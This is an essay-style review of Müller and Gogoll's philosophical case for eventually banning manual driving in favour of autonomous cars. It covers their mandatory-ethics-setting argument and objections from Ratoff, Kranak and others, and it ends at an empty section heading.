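# Müller and Gogoll on whether manual driving should eventually be outlawed

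## The authors' earlier case for one ethics setting in every car

*Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?* (2020) is an article by Julian F. Müller and Jan Gogoll in the journal *Science and Engineering Ethics*. Müller and Gogoll imagine a future in which fully autonomous cars, which need no human attention, are significantly safer than cars driven by people. They ask whether a ban on manual driving would then be morally defensible, and conclude that the state should ban it from regular traffic on public roads. They also make a proposal meant to reconcile the ban with people's fondness for driving.

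According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2024), Müller took his doctorate at the Technical University of Munich, held posts at Hamburg and Brown, and became professor of political philosophy at Graz in April 2024. Gogoll works on behavioural economics and ethics at bidt, a Bavarian institute for research on digitalisation. His staff profile there, *Dr. Jan Gogoll*, also lists a former post at the Munich university's Chair of Business Ethics. Christoph Lütge, who holds that chair, co-supervised Müller's thesis and has written with him on "order ethics", a school that seeks moral improvement more through the rules people live under than through their motives. Müller and Gogoll's work on cars belongs to this school, and in 2022 they published a defence of the school's approach to crashes.

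The idea of a ban came from the technology industry. On 17 March 2015 Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, told an audience at a conference of the chipmaker Nvidia in San Jose that people might one day outlaw driving because it is too dangerous. Roberts (2015), in *Elon Musk*, quotes him as saying, "You can't have a person driving a two-ton death machine." Musk softened the remark on Twitter the same day, writing that Tesla was strongly in favour of letting people drive and always would be, but that the public might outlaw human-driven cars once self-driving ones became safer. He added, "Hopefully not." He did not expect this soon. Korosec (2015), in *Elon Musk*, has him saying that "legacy cars" would stay on the road for some time, and REINS's *Should we expect a ban on human drivers?*, a blog post from a Utrecht research project, gives his estimate for the switch to autonomous cars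 as about 20 years. Musk was forecasting what the public would do, while Müller and Gogoll examined whether the public would be right to do it.

Before considering whether manual driving should be outlawed, Gogoll and Müller (2016) addressed the narrower problem of crashes that an autonomous car can no longer avoid. In *Autonomous Cars*, which appeared online in 2016 and in print in 2017, they argue that the law should require every car to follow the same rule in such crashes.

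### The tunnel case and the appeal of personal choice

The philosopher Jason Millar devised the best-known example. An autonomous car is carrying one passenger along a narrow mountain road towards a tunnel. A child runs into the road and falls just in front of the entrance. The car cannot brake in time, so it must either go straight on and kill the child or swerve into the rock beside the tunnel and kill the passenger.

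Nobody expects a human driver in this position to follow a principle. Pan (2022) explains why software is different in *Autonomous cars*, a set of slides that follows Gogoll and Müller's paper step by step. A computer feels no adrenalin and can take in a lot of information, and it needs some default response even if nobody has given it a specific order. Handing control back to the passenger is no solution either, because human reactions are often too slow, as Nyholm (2018) notes in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, a survey of the debate. Somebody therefore has to choose the rule beforehand, and people disagree deeply about what it should be.

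Liberal societies usually leave matters of moral disagreement to the individual. For cars, this would mean a personal ethics setting (PES), a rule for unavoidable crashes that each user chooses for their own car. A PES respects autonomy, and neither the government nor carmakers have any obvious moral authority to tell a person when to die for strangers. Millar defends personal choice by arguing that a car should act as a proxy for its owner's moral outlook. Giuseppe Contissa and colleagues have proposed an "ethical knob" that a car's user can turn to the setting they prefer.

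The alternative is a mandatory ethics setting (MES), one such rule that the law imposes on every autonomous car. One argument for it is that some people would choose badly. Nyholm reports that Patrick Lin called adjustable settings a "terrible idea" because some owners might choose on racist grounds. Gogoll and Müller argue that even ordinary, fairly decent people would bring about a result they all dislike if they chose their own settings.

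### How free choice turns into a prisoner's dilemma

A prisoner's dilemma is a situation in which each person does better by acting selfishly, but everyone ends up worse off than if no one had. Ethics settings could produce one, as an example with illustrative numbers (not Gogoll and Müller's) shows. Two drivers, A and B, each choose between a setting that minimises overall harm and a selfish setting that protects the car's own occupants however much this harms others. Suppose that a selfish setting benefits its owner by 1, through a better chance of survival, and harms the other driver by 3.

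| | B minimises harm | B is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **A minimises harm** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −3, B: 1 |
| **A is selfish** | A: 1, B: −3 | A: −2, B: −2 |

If B minimises harm, A gets 1 by being selfish and 0 by minimising harm. If B is selfish, A gets −2 by being selfish and −3 by minimising harm. The selfish setting is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both choose it and get −2, although both would get 0 if they both minimised harm.

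Gogoll and Müller illustrate this game with a character called Johanna, who plays it against everyone else in traffic. Traffic would be safest if all users chose a harm-minimising setting. But even if Johanna believes that everybody else has done so, she still has a strong reason to privately set her own car to value her life above all others. Good character does not prevent this for long. In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović recounts the argument that people who begin with a moral setting switch once they see that selfish users are taking advantage of them. The result, in Gogoll and Müller's words, is a world where "nobody is ready to sacrifice themselves for the greater number", and more people die on the roads.

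They also quantify the loss. Suppose three people are randomly assigned seats in two cars, two in one car and one in the other, and the cars meet in a situation where everyone in one of them must die. If both cars have selfish settings, and each car's software is equally likely to determine the outcome, the expected number of deaths is 1.5. Under an MES, the person alone in a car always dies, so the expected number is 1. Before the seats are assigned, each person's chance of dying is therefore a third under an MES, compared with a half under selfish settings.

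Gogoll and Müller describe their approach as contractarian because it starts from what each person has a self-interested reason to want, not from the moral value of saving the greater number. They conclude that everyone should want a car that might sacrifice them, provided everyone else's car follows the same rule.

Much of the argument depends on each person being equally likely to sit in either car. In the example, someone who always travels alone and meets the fuller car is certain to die under the MES but has a one-half chance of dying under selfish settings, so the mandatory rule leaves that person worse off. Gogoll and Müller come close to this problem in a note, where they ask whether an MES would encourage people to share cars to lower their risk of being targeted. They think more car-sharing would not be bad ecologically, and that people would be highly unlikely to pay companions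 to ride along for safety. This does not solve the problem for people who usually drive alone, though in real life they are also sometimes pedestrians or passengers in someone else's car, which brings the chances closer to equal.

### Why the state has to step in

Individuals cannot escape a prisoner's dilemma by behaving better, because anyone who does so alone bears the loss. Gogoll and Müller doubt that carmakers could solve the problem by agreeing on a common standard, because manufacturers are spread across the globe and a standard that goes against what customers want to buy is especially hard to maintain. That leaves the government, which could write a rule into the technical standards that bind manufacturers. The rule is a single maxim: "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

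Gogoll and Müller admit that the maxim is less simple than it looks. They leave open whether every life should count equally regardless of age, and whether "all people affected" includes pedestrians or only people in motor vehicles.

The evidence on whether people would choose selfishly is mixed. Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues found that people want other people's cars to minimise harm but prefer for themselves a car that would save them, as the argument requires. Bracanović cites a poll in which 64% of participants would sacrifice even a child to save themselves. But Krügel reports a representative survey in Germany that asked participants how an autonomous car should position itself in different traffic situations, where the danger to each road user was a matter of degree. Participants were willing to take on some risk themselves for the benefit of others. Small shifts of risk are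 much closer to everyday traffic than a choice between two certain deaths, so people may be less inclined to choose selfish settings than the tunnel case suggests. They might still choose them, since what people accept in a survey can differ from what they would buy.

Philosophers have mostly attacked other parts of the argument. Nyholm rejects its contractarian starting point. He argues that after a fatal crash, people will want to know which moral value justified the way it happened, and that an appeal to what was prudent for everyone beforehand does not identify one. He also reports an objection by Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White that people can be more or less involved in a risky situation and that their rights should vary accordingly. This objection is strong when a car hits a pedestrian on the pavement to save its five passengers. The passengers chose to travel by car and the pedestrian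 did not, but a rule that only minimises harm gives that difference no weight.

Bracanović agrees that selfish settings would raise the number of deaths but thinks an MES is also wrong. He argues that it replaces a person's moral judgement with the state's, uses some people merely as means to save others, and would spread fear, because people would know that any car might sacrifice its passengers or a bystander. He would give cars no rule for choosing between lives. These objections concern whether the state may impose the maxim and do not challenge the reasoning about incentives, which one might hope to apply to manual driving.

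An MES applies only to autonomous cars, so a person who dislikes the rule can avoid it by continuing to drive manually. Nyholm observes that even a utilitarian might therefore recommend cars that protect their owners, if this persuaded enough people to give up ordinary cars that total deaths fell.

### The same model applied to manual driving

In a note to their 2016 paper, Gogoll and Müller already mention the fear of a ban on manual driving. They write that people who enjoy driving might worry that autonomous cars will prove so much safer that Musk's prediction comes true. They give this as an example of how someone could see autonomous cars as a problem even though, ethically, the cars promise great progress.

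One possible answer to such drivers uses the prisoner's dilemma. This application is not Gogoll and Müller's, and its numbers are again only illustrative. The benefit of driving here means what a person gains from steering the car rather than being driven to the same place. The risk means the extra danger a human driver poses to someone else, compared with an autonomous car.

In the first case, each of two drivers gains 1 from driving and loses 3 when the other drives, which gives the payoffs in the table above. Each prefers to drive whatever the other does, so both end at −2. A ban would bring both back to 0, so these drivers have the same reason to welcome it that Johanna has to welcome an MES.

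Now suppose that driving is worth 4 to each of them, and the harm each suffers from the other's driving is still 3. If both drive, each ends up with 1, whereas under a ban each gets 0. Both are better off when driving is allowed, despite the danger, so there is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. The dilemma exists only if driving is worth less to each driver than the harm he or she suffers from the other's driving. That condition is easily met for people who are indifferent to steering, but it may well fail for the enthusiasts, whom a ban would have to convince.

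The result changes again if each driver also lowers the payoff of a pedestrian, who never drives, by 3. With two drivers on the road, the pedestrian gets −6 and no benefit in return. The drivers still get 1 each, so they have no self-interested reason to agree to a ban, but the pedestrian has a strong reason to want one. Neither a ban nor its absence makes all three better off than the alternative, so mutual advantage gives no basis for choosing between them.

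One could try to repair the argument by supposing, as in the example of the three people and two cars, that nobody knows which position they will occupy. The average result of free driving is then (1 + 1 − 6) / 3, or about −1.3, so all three would choose the ban. But this repair has two weaknesses. First, car users really do move between full and empty cars, whereas many people know that they will never drive, and keen drivers know that they will. Asking drivers to ignore that knowledge means asking them to be impartial, which is a moral demand rather than an appeal to their interests. Second, the result depends on how much people like driving. Once driving is worth more than 6 to each driver, the average becomes positive, and the same impartial reasoning supports letting both drive at the pedestrian's expense.

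The earlier argument therefore cannot justify a ban on manual driving by itself. It can show that some drivers would gain from a ban, but it gives a devoted driver no reason to stop driving manually for the sake of pedestrians. Müller and Gogoll needed an argument about the risk that drivers impose on others to provide that reason.

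## The argument for a ban and the proposal for people who enjoy driving

In *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?*, Müller and Gogoll look for that reason in the danger that drivers create for other people. Their conclusion covers only regular traffic in a future with much safer cars, so on this view people who drive today do nothing wrong, and neither would someone who drove on a closed circuit after the ban. The detailed steps below are reconstructed from the article's abstract and notes and do not follow Müller and Gogoll's own wording or numbering, except for the conclusions they draw from a thought experiment about a hand grenade.

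### Why people may endanger others by driving

Drivers expose other people to a risk of injury or death. Imposing such a risk on strangers normally requires a good reason, yet hardly anyone thinks it wrong to drive to work. According to *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* (2016), most philosophers would sooner reject a theory of risk that condemned driving than conclude that driving was wrong. That doesn't explain why driving is permissible, and a reason that holds today may not hold once safer cars exist.

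One possible reason is that each risk in traffic is too small to matter morally, which Müller and Gogoll call the threshold explanation. If it were right, the case for a ban would fail, because a risk that is too small to matter does not start to matter when somebody invents a way to reduce it. They therefore have to show that the explanation does not hold for traffic, though they allow in a note that it may fit other cases.

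The risk of driving looks larger over a lifetime than over a single trip, which almost never kills anyone. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* reports up to 1.35 million road deaths a year worldwide. In a population of about 7.6 billion, that is roughly 1 death per 5,600 people each year. At the same rate over 70 years, about 1 person in 80 would die on the road. The figure includes drivers who kill only themselves, so the risk from other people's driving is lower, and it varies widely between countries. A defender of the threshold could also reply that each driver is responsible only for their own trips.

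### The hand grenade

Müller and Gogoll took their thought experiment from a debate about vaccination. In *A libertarian case for mandatory vaccination* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that even libertarians, who think the state may coerce people only to stop them from wrongfully harming others, should accept compulsory vaccines. He relies on a "clean hands principle", which forbids taking part in collectively imposing unjust harm or risk. In *The Implications of Libertarianism for Compulsory Vaccination* (2017), Bernstein points out that driving puts others at far greater risk than going unvaccinated does. Brennan therefore needs to explain why his argument does not forbid driving too.

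*Libertarianism and Collective Action* (2018), a reply to Brennan, describes several of his cases. In one, somebody plants a bomb with a 1 in 10,000 chance of exploding. In another, ten sharpshooters are about to kill a child and invite an eleventh person to fire too. Brennan holds that joining them is wrong, even though the child will die anyway. The reply objects that each bullet is enough to kill, whereas one more unvaccinated person in a well-vaccinated population adds almost no risk for others. This objection does not apply to driving, since a single driver can kill a pedestrian.

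Müller and Gogoll call their hand grenade case a "slight variation" on one of Brennan's thought experiments. Likely models are the bomb and a version of the firing squad that involves probabilities. In a similar case, invented here for illustration, a man enjoys throwing a faulty hand grenade among passers-by. The chance that it will kill one of them equals the chance that a driver will kill somebody on an ordinary trip. Most of the passers-by would complain and expect the police to stop him, which suggests that a risk of that size is not too small to matter.

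Müller and Gogoll say their own case is meant to show only that the risk in traffic is not negligible, so the threshold explanation fails, and that people do not accept exposure to such risks without some form of compensation.

Even these two conclusions can be challenged. People may object to the man with the grenade because he frightens them or risks their lives for fun, whatever the odds. A heavy flowerpot on a balcony rail could be just as likely to kill a passer-by but would cause much less outrage. Still, if the owner could move the pot without giving anything up, most people would expect them to do so. That weaker reaction is enough for the rest of the argument, which requires only that small risks to others need some justification.

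### What people get in return for the risk

For Brennan, the compensation is the benefit people get from road traffic, not money. He uses a test from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whose work on acceptable risk Müller and Gogoll also cite. Under this test, exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it belongs to an "equitable social system of risk-taking" that works to that person's advantage. Driving passes because, as Bernstein summarises Brennan's view, everyone benefits from being allowed to drive, while the bomb fails because its victims get nothing in return. On this view, a pedestrian puts up with other people's cars and in exchange can take a taxi or have goods delivered by road.

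This compensation has to reach the person who bears the risk, and a driver's enjoyment does not benefit a pedestrian. In the earlier example of two drivers and a pedestrian, driving could be so valuable to the drivers that the average result favoured letting them drive. Hansson's test rules out this justification because the system must work to the pedestrian's own advantage.

Present traffic may not pass the test for everybody. Santoni de Sio and Fossa (2023), in *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy*, write that people who cannot drive because of physical or cognitive impairments have limited and expensive access to road transport. They face the danger of traffic but benefit from it less than others do. Autonomous cars could make the roads safer for them and let them travel independently.

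Bernstein raises a different difficulty, that Brennan cannot consistently use Hansson's test. The test judges risks by whether they increase welfare, but libertarians refuse to restrict liberty for the sake of welfare. This is a serious problem for an argument addressed to libertarians, but less so for Müller and Gogoll, whose case for a ban can succeed without convincing libertarians. Still, a driver who values the freedom to drive for its own sake could make a similar complaint.

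### From drunk driving to a ban

Every country accepts some danger on its roads for the sake of convenience. A speed limit of walking pace would save many lives but make cars nearly useless. Müller and Gogoll observe that countries differ in how much danger they accept, but usually forbid behaviour they consider unnecessarily risky, such as drunk driving and reckless speeding. A risk to others is unnecessary if a person could avoid it and still keep the benefits of the activity. Drunk driving is such a risk because a drunk driver reaches the same destination as a sober one, and the additional danger gives other road users nothing.

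With safer cars available, the same reasoning would apply to sober drivers. The argument can be set out in six steps:

1. Manual driving exposes other people to a risk of death that is large enough to need a justification.
2. Such a risk is justified only if the people exposed to it receive adequate compensation.
3. At present they do, because they benefit from a convenient system of transport that nobody can yet provide at much lower risk.
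4. Once autonomous cars are significantly safer and offer the same convenience, the extra risk of manual driving no longer contributes anything to that system.
5. The state should forbid people to impose unnecessary risks on others in traffic, as it already does with drunk driving.
6. The state should therefore ban manual driving from regular traffic.

By this argument, driving can be permissible now and impermissible later even if drivers do not get worse. A careful driver in the future might brake and steer exactly as well as a careful driver today, but would have a way to make the same journey that endangered others less. Müller and Gogoll cite Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard's article *When human beings are like drunk robots*, which makes the comparison with alcohol in its title.

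The argument also does not depend on protecting drivers from themselves, so it is compatible with John Stuart Mill's Harm Principle, which holds that the state may coerce people only to prevent harm to others. Under this principle, the risk a person takes by racing alone on an empty track gives the state no reason to intervene.

The fourth step is the easiest to dispute, because it assumes that people can give up driving without losing any benefit that counts. Many travellers would be better off. Santoni de Sio and Fossa expect full automation to let people use their travel time as they like and to spare them stress and fatigue. They also mention people who distrust the technology or don't want to accept its privacy risks. For those people, an autonomous car would be less attractive than an ordinary one even if it cost the same and arrived just as quickly.

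### Pleasure, fast motorways and pollution

Most obviously, a ban would take away the pleasure of driving. The response is that only the driver gets the pleasure, while others share the danger. In a note, Müller and Gogoll distinguish between doing something for pleasure and doing it for self-protection. A person who endangers others to save their own life has a better excuse than one who does so for fun.

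Yet the law already lets people endanger others for fun, for example by taking a car out on a Sunday afternoon with no destination. This seems to show that societies count pleasure among the benefits that can justify risk, contrary to the fifth step. One reply is that a law against pleasure trips would be nearly impossible to enforce, since the police cannot tell them from necessary ones. Autonomous cars would remove that obstacle, because the police could enforce a ban on manual driving without knowing why anyone was travelling. This reply explains why the law might tolerate pleasure trips despite their danger, but it does not prove that people regard them as unjustified.

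Germany's motorways look like another counterexample, since parts of the Autobahn have no general speed limit. Müller and Gogoll answer that German law still requires drivers to go slowly enough to keep control of the car, and to adapt their speed to traffic, weather, the state of the road, their own skill and their car. If excessive speed is a major factor in an accident, the driver can be liable even though the speed itself was not an offence. These rules weaken the counterexample but do not fully remove it, because a skilled driver on a clear road may still legally choose a speed that adds some danger for others and saves only a few minutes.

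Müller and Gogoll also compare the risks of driving with those of burning fuel. Someone who drives an inefficient car when a cleaner one would do just as well also seems to impose an unnecessary risk, so consistency might require a ban on such cars. Bernstein uses this example against Brennan, arguing that inefficient cars do a great deal of damage together, though each does a negligible amount, and that Brennan's principle would let the state prohibit them. Müller and Gogoll distinguish the two cases by responsibility. When one driver injures another, it is usually clear who did it, but the causal chain from exhaust fumes to an illness is much more complicated.

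That difference matters when a court decides whom to punish or who should pay damages, but it matters less when a legislature decides which cars to allow, because the legislature can act on the total harm without tracing each death to a particular driver. Someone who accepts the argument against manual driving should therefore also be ready to accept stricter rules on pollution, which is a drawback only for people who already oppose such rules.

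Another worry is that a ban would take moral choices away from drivers. Santoni de Sio and Fossa call driving "a moral experience", since people show care or contempt for others in how they overtake or approach a crossing. An autonomous car makes these decisions itself. Müller and Gogoll mention that letting users select the car's ethics setting could give some of the choice back, but add that whether this would be morally desirable is a different matter. Their earlier paper argued that it would not be. If the law adopted both of their recommendations, a mandatory ethics setting and a ban on manual driving, people who object to the setting could no longer avoid it by driving manually.

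### Room for people who enjoy driving

Müller and Gogoll expect car enthusiasts to resist the ban, so their closing proposal has to preserve some of what people like about driving without bringing back the risk that justified the ban. Two arrangements fit the abstract and notes, but neither can be attributed to Müller and Gogoll.

The simpler arrangement would move manual driving to places outside regular traffic, such as racetracks or private roads. Everyone there could know the danger and agree to it, and the owner could keep pedestrians away. Kranak (2020), in *Will Autonomous Vehicles Eliminate a Right to Drive?*, sets out to defend a right to drive but reaches a similar position. He tries and fails to derive the right from less controversial rights such as freedom of movement. He then defends it on the basis of its consequences, but concludes that the danger to non-drivers and the damage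 to property limit it to non-public roads.

How much this would preserve depends on why a person drives. Santoni de Sio and Fossa trace much of the appeal of driving to control and to self-expression through steering, accelerating and braking. A track offers both, perhaps more than a commute in heavy traffic does, but people can't use it to drive themselves somewhere or change their route on a whim. It also wouldn't help people who drive because they distrust autonomous cars, since they would still need one to get to work. Enthusiasts would have to travel to a track and pay to use it, so a pleasure that now comes with ordinary journeys could become a hobby for people with money and time.

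The other arrangement would let people drive on public roads while software prevented dangerous manoeuvres. Müller and Gogoll use a condensed version of the US road safety regulator's five-level scale, which runs from no automation to full self-driving. With such a scale, one can ask how much control a person can keep before the danger returns. They set aside whether people should always be able to take control in an emergency. An emergency mode that drivers could switch on whenever they liked would make the ban easy to evade.

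Supervised driving would preserve the journey as well as the steering, but software that intervened only at the last moment would sometimes be too late, and earlier intervention would make the driver feel less in charge. Santoni de Sio and Fossa suggest that even a speed control might be objectionable on grounds of autonomy if drivers could not override it in an emergency. A supervised car would fully satisfy the argument for a ban only if it were as safe for others as a fully autonomous one. If it were slightly more dangerous, Müller and Gogoll would have to say whether the pleasure of driving can justify a small extra risk after all. Allowing that risk would make the proposal more generous to enthusiasts, but it would weaken the claim that the state should forbid every unnecessary risk.

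The case for a mandatory ethics setting appealed to each road user's self-interest, whereas the later case for a ban depends on what the people endangered by a driver receive in return. Mutual advantage still explains why ordinary driving is acceptable now, but a driver can no longer defeat the case for a ban by saying that they would rather take the risk. However, the later argument needs a moral premise that the earlier one avoided, namely that people may not endanger others merely for their own enjoyment.

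## The case for a right to drive

The philosopher William Ratoff (2022), in *Self-driving Cars and the Right to Drive*, rejects that premise as a basis for law. He does not dispute that autonomous cars could save many people. Even a 10% cut in road accidents, he points out, would prevent about 135,000 deaths a year worldwide. He also allows that people may one day have a moral duty to stop driving manually. But he thinks the state may not force them to stop, and he argues for this in three steps:

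1. The state may forbid an activity only if it violates the rights of other people.
2. A person who drives manually on public roads instead of using an autonomous car violates nobody's rights.
3. The state may therefore not require people to use autonomous cars.

### Harm as a violation of rights

Ratoff's argument starts with his version of the Harm Principle. Supporters of a ban can also appeal to Mill's principle, since manual driving endangers others, so much depends on what counts as harm. Ratoff follows a common reading of Mill on which one person harms another only by violating the other's rights. He defends it with the example of divorce. Leaving a marriage may cause a spouse great suffering, and if all suffering counted as harm, the state could forbid divorce. That broader reading would leave almost nothing of the area of personal freedom Mill wanted to protect.

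Mill based the principle on utilitarianism, but Ratoff bases it on natural rights, in the tradition of the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick. Ratoff holds that these rights limit what the state may do, even for good ends.

The Harm Principle can't settle whether the state may ban driving without an account of what rights people have. The philosopher Nils Holtug objects that a theory of justice detailed enough to list those rights would settle questions of coercion without the principle. Ratoff replies that this doesn't affect his argument, because everyone who accepts the principle agrees that the state may not forbid an activity that violates no rights. That is true, but his argument then depends almost entirely on the second step. If pedestrians have a right not to face avoidable danger from cars, the principle doesn't protect drivers from a ban.

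### When an unnecessary risk violates a right

Ratoff accepts that people have roughly the kind of right that Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard use to defend a ban. This right explains why someone who speeds recklessly through a residential area wrongs the people who live there, even if nobody gets hurt. It also explains why the law may forbid drunk driving and require indicator lights instead of hand signals. Ratoff agrees that manual driving will create an unnecessary risk once autonomous cars offer the same transport and convenience more safely.

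Ratoff denies that people have a right against every unnecessary risk. Someone running in the street could knock a passer-by over and injure them, and could avoid the risk by using a treadmill at home. Hardly anyone thinks the runner violates the rights of passers-by. Ratoff concludes that people have a right only against *significant* unnecessary risks, those above some threshold, though he does not say exactly where it lies.

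The example of running outdoors instead of on a treadmill works for a runner who would enjoy the treadmill just as much and goes outside from habit. For other runners, one could object that the risk is not unnecessary, because a treadmill doesn't offer fresh air and scenery. Some risks do seem too small to give anyone a complaint, but the difficulty is showing that the risk of manual driving is one of them.

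### The comparison with a drive for pleasure

Ratoff tries to show this without fixing the threshold, by comparing manual driving with something people already accept. Let X be the risk to others from a trip in a manually driven car, and Y the smaller risk from the same trip in an autonomous car. Someone who chooses to drive manually adds X − Y to the risk that others face.

Suppose a person takes a car out for fun instead of staying at home to watch television. Staying at home poses almost no risk to others, so the trip adds the full risk of manual driving. Choosing to drive manually instead of using a self-driving car adds less risk, because the self-driving car would also pose some. If the pleasure drive does not add enough risk to violate others' rights, neither does the choice to drive manually. Ratoff thinks the pleasure drive obviously violates nobody's rights, and concludes that manual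 driving will not either.

The example of driving for pleasure is a strong reply to the claim that driving becomes wrong when a safer alternative appears. People who drive for pleasure have always had safer alternatives, such as playing the piano or going for a walk, and we have not concluded that their driving is wrong.

The comparison holds only for equal distances. A commuter who drives 10,000 miles a year adds far more risk than someone who takes one short pleasure drive. If an autonomous car carried a fifth of the risk, the commuter would add as much risk by driving manually as 8,000 miles of pleasure driving would. Ratoff could accept this, because he thinks that even a pleasure trip across the United States violates nobody's rights.

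Ratoff is less convincing when he treats driving for pleasure as obviously innocent. In *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, published in its final form in 2024, the philosophers Vikram Bhargava and Brian Berkey hold that driving on public roads merely for pleasure is often wrong even today, and that current norms do not take the risk to others seriously enough. They do not discuss Ratoff, but anyone who agrees with them can accept his arithmetic and still reject his conclusion.

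### Ratoff's figures

Ratoff uses US figures for 2014 to show how small the danger of a pleasure drive is. Road crashes killed 32,675 people that year, and vehicles travelled 3,026 billion miles. He writes that this amounts to one death for every 1.08 million miles, but dividing the miles by the deaths gives one for about every 93 million. He probably misread a rate, since NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, lists 1.08 deaths per 100 million miles for 2014.

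The mistake makes his case look weaker than it is. With his figure, a 3,000-mile drive across the country would have about a 1 in 360 chance of involving a death. With the correct figure, the chance is about 1 in 31,000, and for a 10-mile drive it is about 1 in 9 million. These chances include the driver's own death, so the danger to other people is lower. It is even lower for sober drivers, because 9,967 of the deaths that year happened in alcohol-impaired-driving crashes, according to NHTSA.

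The correction does not change the number of people who died. About 1 in 9,800 US residents died on the roads in 2014, including drivers who killed only themselves. If autonomous cars with a fifth of the risk had replaced every other vehicle, about 26,000 of those people would have survived. Ratoff's threshold applies to the risk that one driver creates, but a pedestrian faces the risk that all drivers create together. Under Brennan's clean hands principle, which covers collectively imposed risks, that combined risk would count. Ratoff considers it only as a matter of the common good, which he thinks cannot override a driver's rights.

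### Whether drunk driving is different

One might worry that if manual driving adds too little risk to violate rights, drunk driving does not violate them either. Ratoff answers that drunk driving, speeding and the use of hand signals add significantly more risk than choosing to drive manually would. For alcohol, he cites the fact that 28% of US road deaths in 2016 involved an alcohol-impaired driver. That figure shows how dangerous drunk drivers are only when compared with their share of all miles driven. If they drove 28% of those miles, they would be no more dangerous than other drivers. They surely drive far fewer, so Ratoff is right that alcohol adds a lot of risk, but he needs to measure how much in order to compare it with manual driving.

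The choice of measure matters. Suppose, using invented numbers, an autonomous car carries a fifth of a sober driver's risk, and a drunk driver carries five times the sober driver's risk.

| Choice | Risk to others | Ratio to the safer option | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving sober instead of using an autonomous car | X instead of 0.2X | 5 | 0.8X |
| Driving drunk instead of sober | 5X instead of X | 5 | 4X |
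| Driving for fun instead of staying at home | X instead of about 0 | Extremely large | X |

The sober driver of the future is as bad as today's drunk driver when judged by the ratio, but today's drunk driver is five times worse when judged by the added risk. Ratoff needs to use the added risk, while manual driving looks most like drunk driving when judged by the ratio.

The ratio cannot be the right measure on its own. Almost any risk is enormous compared with a risk near zero, so judged by the ratio alone, the pleasure driver would be far worse than the drunk driver, and the runner in the street might be too. The ratio would also keep rising as autonomous cars improved. If they carried a fiftieth of the sober driver's risk, the ratio would be 50, although the driver would be adding only 0.98X.

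Added risk avoids these results but has an awkward consequence. Choosing to drive can never add more risk than X, however safe autonomous cars become. If the threshold lies above X, no technical progress could make manual driving a violation of rights.

Existing traffic law creates a more serious problem for Ratoff. Suppose that driving slightly above the speed limit raises the risk from X to 1.5X. That increase is smaller than the 0.8X added by manual driving. If adding 0.8X violates nobody's rights, then neither does mild speeding, and the state may not forbid it. Ratoff's example of dangerous speeding is someone driving at 150 miles per hour, but speed limits also apply to people who exceed them slightly. Similarly, a careful driver who used hand signals instead of indicator lights might add less than 0.8X, yet Ratoff thinks the state may require the lights.

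The length of the trip matters too. With the numbers in the table, a drunk driver who goes one mile adds four units of risk, while a sober driver who goes ten miles instead of using an autonomous car adds eight. To condemn only the drunk driver, Ratoff would have to set his threshold per mile instead of per trip.

In *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, Bhargava and Berkey instead ask how hard it would be for a person to avoid the added risk. They argue that switching to an autonomous car will usually be less trouble than finding a sober driver or waiting to sober up, though they do not claim that manual driving will add as much danger as alcohol does. On this view, imposing even a fairly small added risk can be wrong if the driver could easily avoid it, which also explains why the law can forbid mild speeding.

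### What each side has to give up

Müller and Gogoll reject the view that traffic is acceptable because its risk falls below a threshold, partly because people would object to a man with a hand grenade even if he were no more likely to kill them than a passing car. Ratoff needs a threshold that an ordinary drive does not reach, so he has to explain why the man would violate anyone's rights when he poses no greater risk.

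Ratoff cannot easily reply that the man has no good reason for what he does. In a note, Ratoff imagines someone who drives around a city because of an untreated compulsion rather than for pleasure, and he says that this person has no excuse but does nothing wrong. If a driver needs no good reason for imposing a risk of this size, the lack of one cannot be what makes it wrong for the man to do what he does with the grenade. Ratoff would have to point to something else, such as the fear it causes, or accept that the man violates nobody's rights. He would also have to accept that the state may not forbid mild speeding, or explain why it differs from manual driving.

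Müller and Gogoll need to address driving for pleasure. If the risk of manual driving is large enough to need a justification, people who drive for fun today need one too. Müller and Gogoll could reply that pleasure drives belong to a traffic system that benefits everybody. But a pedestrian gets nothing from a stranger's Sunday drive, and if the general benefits of traffic can excuse that drive now, they might excuse manual driving later. Müller and Gogoll would be more consistent if they admitted that some driving for pleasure is already wrong, even if the law has practical reasons to allow it.

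This is uncomfortable to admit, but it seems easier to accept than the view that the state cannot justifiably ban mild speeding. People may regard pleasure drives as harmless mainly because they are used to them.

Supporters of a ban can also reject Ratoff's first step. The legal scholar Michael Dorf in effect does this when he defends a ban because it would save many lives. Ratoff objects that justifying coercion this way would also let the state confiscate 99.9% of Jeff Bezos's wealth if that made the world better, and imprison people for their own safety after they had attempted suicide.

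Neither objection shows that only violations of rights can justify a law. Someone can hold that the state may coerce people only to protect others, which rules out punishing attempted suicide, and still count many small risks that together kill thousands of people as a harm to others. The Bezos example involves taking almost everything a person owns, whereas a ban on manual driving would take away one way of using a car. A person could object to the confiscation because of its size and still accept the ban.

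### A right to drive away from public roads

Kranak defends a weaker right that holds only on non-public roads. He assumes that every car owner will be able to afford an autonomous car. He could not derive the right from freedom of movement, probably in part because a passenger in an autonomous car can reach the same places as a driver.

In his argument from consequences, he considers two possible reasons for a ban: protecting drivers from themselves and protecting everyone else. Only the second leads him to limit the right. In practice, this limit comes close to banning manual driving from regular traffic, but drivers would have a claim against the state if it tried to close racetracks merely because drivers sometimes hurt themselves there.

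A right that rests on consequences depends on the facts. If new software made manually driven cars almost as safe as autonomous ones, Kranak's reason for keeping them off public roads would weaken.

Some politicians want a much stronger right. According to *How self-driving cars threaten autonomy*, an article by the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a campaign group, one Texas lawmaker introduced a bill to create a constitutional right to travel in a vehicle using human decision-making. Unlike Kranak's, this right would be of little use unless it covered public roads.

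### The German objections to compulsion

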